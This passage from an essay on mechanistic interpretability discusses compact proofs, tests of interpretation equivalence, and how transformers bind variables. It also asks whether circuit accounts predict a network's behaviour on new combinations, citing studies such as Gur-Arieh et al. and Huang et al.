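Wu and colleagues judged the accounts using compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated most highly. The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the account exactly. A program calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer there, and an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair of inputs. If the limit is 6, the network may well be right, but the proof doesn't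 show it. The share of pairs on which the network is proved right is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

The program's running time measures the proof's length. With brute force, which runs the network on every pair of group elements, that time grows with the cube of the number of elements. With Wu and colleagues' account it grows only with the square, partly because a single run is enough to check the idealised network.

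They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The same account, without networks found to depart from it | 91.7% | |
| Elimination by cosets | 0% | |

The average is 50.4 per cent because the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. In many of the networks with a bound of zero, Wu and colleagues found that the numbers v differed between neurons or that some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. Yet all the networks had the patterns in their weights that the two earlier accounts describe. Those patterns are therefore real, but they also occur in networks whose method nobody has fully worked out, so finding them cannot establish how a network gets its answers.

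A high bound is strong evidence for an account, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence against it, because the bound also depends on how someone turns the informal account into a proof. Wu and colleagues say they may have been too pessimistic in places when they did this for the coset account. Two different accounts could also yield equally good proofs. The method is still harder to satisfy than the swap test, because the idealised network has to stay close to the real one's weights, which prevents the wrong algorithm from passing through a clever choice of mapping.

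The speedup was only threefold here, but it should grow with the size of the group. Wu and colleagues report that, for modular addition, another team proved error bounds in linear time by treating the ReLU neurons as if they were approximating an integral.

### When two interpretations count as one

Some rival accounts may only be different descriptions of the same thing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They turn this definition into a test of whether two models work in the same way, which does not require describing how either works.

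The test first creates a variant of each model by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour. It then checks whether the variant's activations resemble those of its parent model more than those of the other model. If the parent is closer only half the time, the activations do not distinguish the two models, and the score is 1. If the parent is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each program into 100 transformers. Pairs of transformers with the same program got high scores, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting program with a counting program averaged 0.01. They then tested language models completing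 sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

This result is promising, particularly because Pythia models of very different sizes came out as equivalent, so studying a small one might be enough. But the test compares activations only up to a linear transformation, so it relies on the same assumption that Sutter and colleagues could not justify. It also requires researchers to know which parts of a model do not matter, and each of the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network would imply a different set of irrelevant parts.

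The choice of available tests also matters. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a class of explanations that we cannot tell apart using the available interactions. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

If two accounts of a neural network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, it would be reasonable to treat them as one explanation of that network in two notations. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same observations.

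Few of the rival accounts in this dispute are that similar. The two readings of p and q agree on every ordinary input, but a single swap distinguishes them. The clock and pizza algorithms share their circles and frequencies, and the sums each gets wrong became clear only in a network with one circle left.

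## Do feature accounts predict behaviour on new combinations?

A plain sum of features cannot distinguish "a red square and a blue circle" from "a blue square and a red circle", because it leaves out binding, which is the information about which colour goes with which shape. How well a feature account predicts a network's answers about new scenes therefore depends on how it describes binding.

### Multiplying features

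In the late 1980s Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, proposed that networks could bind features by multiplying them. One vector stands for a role, here a shape, and another for its filler, here a colour. Their tensor product is a table in which each entry of one vector multiplies each entry of the other. Take these four vectors:

red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (0.6, 0.8), circle = (0.8, −0.6)

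A red square is then a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and a blue circle has the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). A scene is the sum of its objects. To find the colour of the square, the network multiplies each row by the vector for "square", entry by entry, and adds the products within each row. For the first scene, the first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

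| Scene | First row | Second row | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 | (1, 0), red |
| Blue square, red circle | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | (0, 1), blue |

This account also predicts errors. The answers are exact only because the vectors for "square" and "circle" are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were 0.2, the answer for the first scene would be red plus a fifth of blue, so a network of this kind should confuse similar shapes more often than dissimilar ones. Tensor products are large, since fifty numbers for colour and fifty for shape make a table of 2,500 entries. Koromilas and colleagues modelled PolySAE's interaction terms on a compressed version of the tensor product.

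Fodor objected that tensor products permit systematicity without requiring it. A network could form the product for a red square but lack the weights to form the one for a blue square. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky accepted part of this, agreeing that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbolic system but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. A researcher who finds the mechanism working on some combinations therefore still has to check it on others.

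### Who loves pie?

In 2024 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models bind related words by giving them matching tags. In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", the model would add one vector to "Pete" and "jam" and a different one to "Ann" and "pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", it would find the name with the same tag as "pie". Feng and Steinhardt found these tags, which they called binding identifiers, in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and Llama families, and could transplant them from one task to another (summarised in Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*).

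Tags are a simple explanation, because the same few could work for any names and foods. They also predict that swapping the tags on "Pete" and "Ann" should make the model answer that Pete loves pie. But Feng and Steinhardt tested only lists of two or three pairs. In later work with Stuart Russell, they could still read the correct bindings from a model's activations when bias or an adversarial prompt had made its answer wrong. Someone who knew only how the model stored its bindings would have expected it to answer correctly.

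Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts to test the usual view that a model finds the position of the relevant clause and then reads the answer from it. For example, the first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and used the new answer to infer what the activation contained.

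| What the copied activation contains | Answer on the first list |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The pointer is useful because a transformer of this kind passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, so a model asked "Who loves tea?" cannot find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". To check that the pointer was different from the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second list so that Ann loved cod, which the first list does not mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the usual layer, but it did when they copied it from the next layer, by which point it had already retrieved the answer.

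All three mechanisms turned out to matter. In a list of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses, as if the model knew the position only roughly. The question word and the pointer then helped it to settle on one clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula:

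score of a clause = (bell curve around the position) + (bonus if it contains the question word) + (bonus if it contains the pointer's target)

Position, word and pointer can each indicate any of the 20 clauses, so there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination, fitted the formula on 70 per cent of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all clauses as equally likely.

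That comparison makes the two extra mechanisms look more important than they are. A formula with only the bell curve scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for, so much of the improvement comes from letting the position be imprecise. Still, the full formula covers all 8,000 combinations with 44 adjustable numbers, so it is far more than a list of results. But it simply adds the three signals, although the researchers found that these can strengthen or weaken one another when they indicate nearby clauses.

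The held-out combinations in this test were combinations of interventions. In an ordinary prompt, all three signals indicate the same clause, and the account predicts that mistakes will mostly occur in the middle of long lists and involve neighbouring clauses. When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of filler among the clauses, the question word had less influence, and the information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. They suggest this may explain why language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. But they did not compare their formula with a rule based only on a model's past mistakes, such as "wrong answers come from neighbouring clauses", which might do nearly as well.

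### Following a chain of variables

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 38 million parameters to run short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign values to variables, and a final line containing the variable whose value the model must give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the final line contains z, the answer is 8. These chains of assignments have up to four steps, and every program also contains other chains as distractions.

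At first the model gave more or less random digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains often begin. Eventually it got more than 99.9 per cent of test programs right.

To see how the model followed a chain, the researchers changed the number at its start and copied activations from the changed run into the original one, one location at a time. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from line to line, mainly in layers 6 to 9. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model uses similar representations at each step. Ten dimensions of the activations held the number and 26 held the variable's name. Swapping only those dimensions had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time for numbers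 and 87 per cent for names.

If variable names and numbers have separate dimensions, the model should work on pairs that were not in its training data. Wu and colleagues trained another model with a tenth of the possible pairs of variable and number left out, and it did about as well as the original.

The account also helps to explain some failures. The model never lost its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the first layers move the number almost directly to the end of the program, without following the chain. The researchers tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. The model remained accurate when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

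Looking inside the finished model was useful because its answers to ordinary programs were nearly all correct and would not have revealed this weakness. But the shortcut was obvious from the model's mistakes halfway through training, so someone who had only watched its answers might have suspected it too. Wu and colleagues use the shortcut to explain the failures but do not report having predicted them.

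Their test of longer chains fits the account less well. The model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. Yet the circuit they traced moves a number roughly one step per layer, starting around layer 6, and the model has only 12 layers. Even in programs with four steps, they could not trace the number past the second step. Anyone who took the circuit to be complete would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail on long chains. The model must handle these chains in some other way that the account leaves out.

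### A circuit for following new rules

The rule in those programs never changes, but in 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on tasks in which the rules change from one task to the next. Each task uses a made-up language with four words for coloured discs and three for operations. For example, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network reads a few examples and then has to interpret a new phrase without any change to its weights. One colour word appears in the examples only on its own, so the network cannot have seen it combined with an operation in that language. Lake and Baroni concluded that their network met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

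Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced how a similar network does this. Suppose a prompt gives the colours of four letters (A is red, B is blue, C is green and D is pink) and one example of an operation S, in which "C S D" becomes "pink green". The question is "B S A". Since S reverses the order, the answer is "red blue". The network gets there in five steps:

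1. The letters A and B pick up their places in the question, so A is marked "third" and B "first".
2. Each colour takes over the mark of its letter. Red is now marked "third" and blue "first".
3. In the example for S, each colour in the result takes over the place of its letter in "C S D". Pink is marked "third" and green "first".
4. To produce its first colour, the network reads the mark on the first colour in that result, which is "third".
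5. It finds the colour that step 2 marked "third", and outputs red.

It then repeats the last two steps for the next colour, reads "first" and outputs blue.

This circuit binds colours to places, and no step depends on which letters or colours the prompt uses, which explains why the network can handle new combinations. The network got 98 per cent of 2,000 new tasks right. Some of their colour assignments or operations had occurred in training, but never in the same overall combination. When Tang and colleagues swapped the places of A and B in the first step, the attention head that performs the last step shifted its attention from red to blue, as they expected. They could not completely change the network's answers, because several heads do similar work.

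They do not show which tasks the network got wrong, or why. One could use the circuit to look for likely failures. In step 4 the network has to find the first, second, third and later colours of the example's result, but no result in its training had more than five. It might well fail on an operation that produces six colours, even if the operation is simple.

### What Lake and Baroni's network gets wrong

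Lake and Baroni had called the best-performing version of their network perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it with the language and examples from the original tests, changing only the phrase it had to interpret. In this language, "x surround y" means x, y, x; "x thrice" means x, x, x; and "after" reverses the order of its two parts. The phrase "red surround yellow after yellow thrice" should therefore give yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

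The network had succeeded when Lake and Baroni tested a version of this phrase with the same colour in all three places, but it often failed with red in the first place and yellow in the others. Averaged over all assignments of words and colours, it gave the intended answer 46 per cent of the time. The phrase has another reading, which groups the words differently, and counting that as correct as well raises the figure to 70 per cent. Accuracy was 62 per cent when green was the colour that the examples had shown only on its own, but 16 per cent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples improved the results, although their order should make no difference.

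The researchers also tried 100 random phrases. The network interpreted 51 of them correctly for every assignment of words and colours, but it got 25 wrong every time. Whether it got the other 24 right depended on the assignment.

The network failed completely on rules slightly outside its training data. It had trained on operations that produce between two and eight discs. It could learn to repeat a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably towards the upper end, but could not learn to repeat it nine times or even to leave it as a single disc. Outside the range, it failed even when it only had to copy the answer from the prompt. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions. One trained without any four-disc results could not reliably learn to produce four discs, although its training had included results with three and five.

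In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) doubt that the original tests were as new as they seemed. Ignoring the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation tasks used a set of operations that also occurred together in at least one of the 100,000 training tasks. On its worst test task, the network answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly. It confused "twice" with "thrice", although the prompt contained several clear examples of "thrice".

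Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of networks like this one. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, they argue that modern networks combine parts about as well as people do when judged by the same standards. They point out that people also use heuristics and break rules, so perfect systematicity is the wrong standard for a model of the mind. They accept that small changes to an input can still have unexpected effects, and that systems for images and text sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that nobody has tested their new phrases on people, though they strongly suspect people would do better.

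No feature account seems to have predicted any of these failures. Researchers found them by giving the network new phrases and checking its answers. The circuit from Tang and colleagues comes from a different network, but even if Lake and Baroni's network works the same way, the circuit would have helped predict only some of the failures. It gives a reason to expect trouble with nine discs, because the network was never trained to find a ninth. But it also suggests that a network trained on results with three and five discs should handle four, since its training included finding the fourth disc. The network might fail on four because it has not learned when to stop, which the circuit's five steps do not explain. They also do not explain why yellow is harder than green.

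Failures like these do not prove that a network lacks separate, reusable parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations. A network may have systematic representations and still give bad answers because a later component does not use them properly. It may also give good answers without such representations. In experiments on whether animals understand "same" and "different", some solved the task by responding to how varied the items were. Behavioural tests alone cannot establish whether a network's representations are systematic, so a feature account could be useful if it predicted which combinations would fail.

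### Comparing predictions with a baseline

In a direct test, a researcher would settle on her account using some combinations, then write down which held-out combinations she expects the network to get right. She would compare her predictions with those of someone who has seen only the network's answers to the first set.

A feature account adds something only if it predicts a network's behaviour on new combinations better than a careful observer could without it. A high score alone means little, because if the network gets 95 per cent of new combinations right, someone who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time. An observer who notices that the network struggles with, say, yellow or long results could do better still.

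How new the combinations are also matters. Vegner and colleagues recommend measuring this with a scale Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. It runs from familiar words in new combinations, but only in positions they occupied in training, to familiar words in positions they never occupied in training. Success at the lowest level is weak evidence that a system will succeed at the highest.

Researchers have occasionally used a circuit to predict a failure. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted that their bracket-counting circuit would fail on long lists. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have carried out the whole test on new combinations of familiar parts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures of generalisation is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

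*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In one of its tasks, Llama 3 8B has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A natural algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Using ordinary prompts, the researchers looked for the parts of the model's activations that correspond to these checks. They then changed the prompts, for example by writing prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

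To do this, they copied the result of a check from the new prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as they should under the algorithm, they predicted that the model would also be right on the new prompt. They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

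| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Causal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The method based on causal variables did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and share little beyond their format, so the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers them. Passing the swap test did not guarantee good predictions. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computes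 them correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

These results are good evidence that knowing the variables a model uses can help predict its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about combinations, since most of the changes affected the prompt's wording or format rather than its combination of parts. The method also needs the model's activations on each new prompt, so it can check an answer as the model produces it, but the test above requires predictions from the account alone. Finally, the model's confidence is only one kind of behavioural evidence, and a predictor that had learned from the model's earlier mistakes might have been harder to beat.

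In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. All the training strings were consistent with two rules. One rule accepts any string with equally many opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every bracket to close properly. The rules disagree about strings such as ")(", which did not occur in training. All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, so their answers on those strings were almost no help in predicting which rule they would follow on new ones.

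In some models trained on strings of brackets, certain attention heads separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the rest. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings more often followed the stricter rule on new strings. A similar pattern appeared in 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model has to move "does" to the front. It can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, and the two rules give different results only on sentences it has not seen.

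These predictions used only activations on familiar inputs, which is closer to the test than Huang and colleagues' method. But they depended on comparing many models trained on the same task, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a large language model trained from different starting points.

The patterns also did not always help to produce the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues made the attention uniform, models with the more common type of bracket-tracking head followed the stricter rule more often. The attention patterns of these heads had therefore been a sign that a model followed the stricter rule, even though they made it less likely to do so. An account can predict behaviour on new inputs and still be wrong about what produces it, so interventions are still needed when its predictions succeed.

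Interventions on familiar inputs are also not enough to predict behaviour on new ones. Making the attention in these heads uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly mattered.
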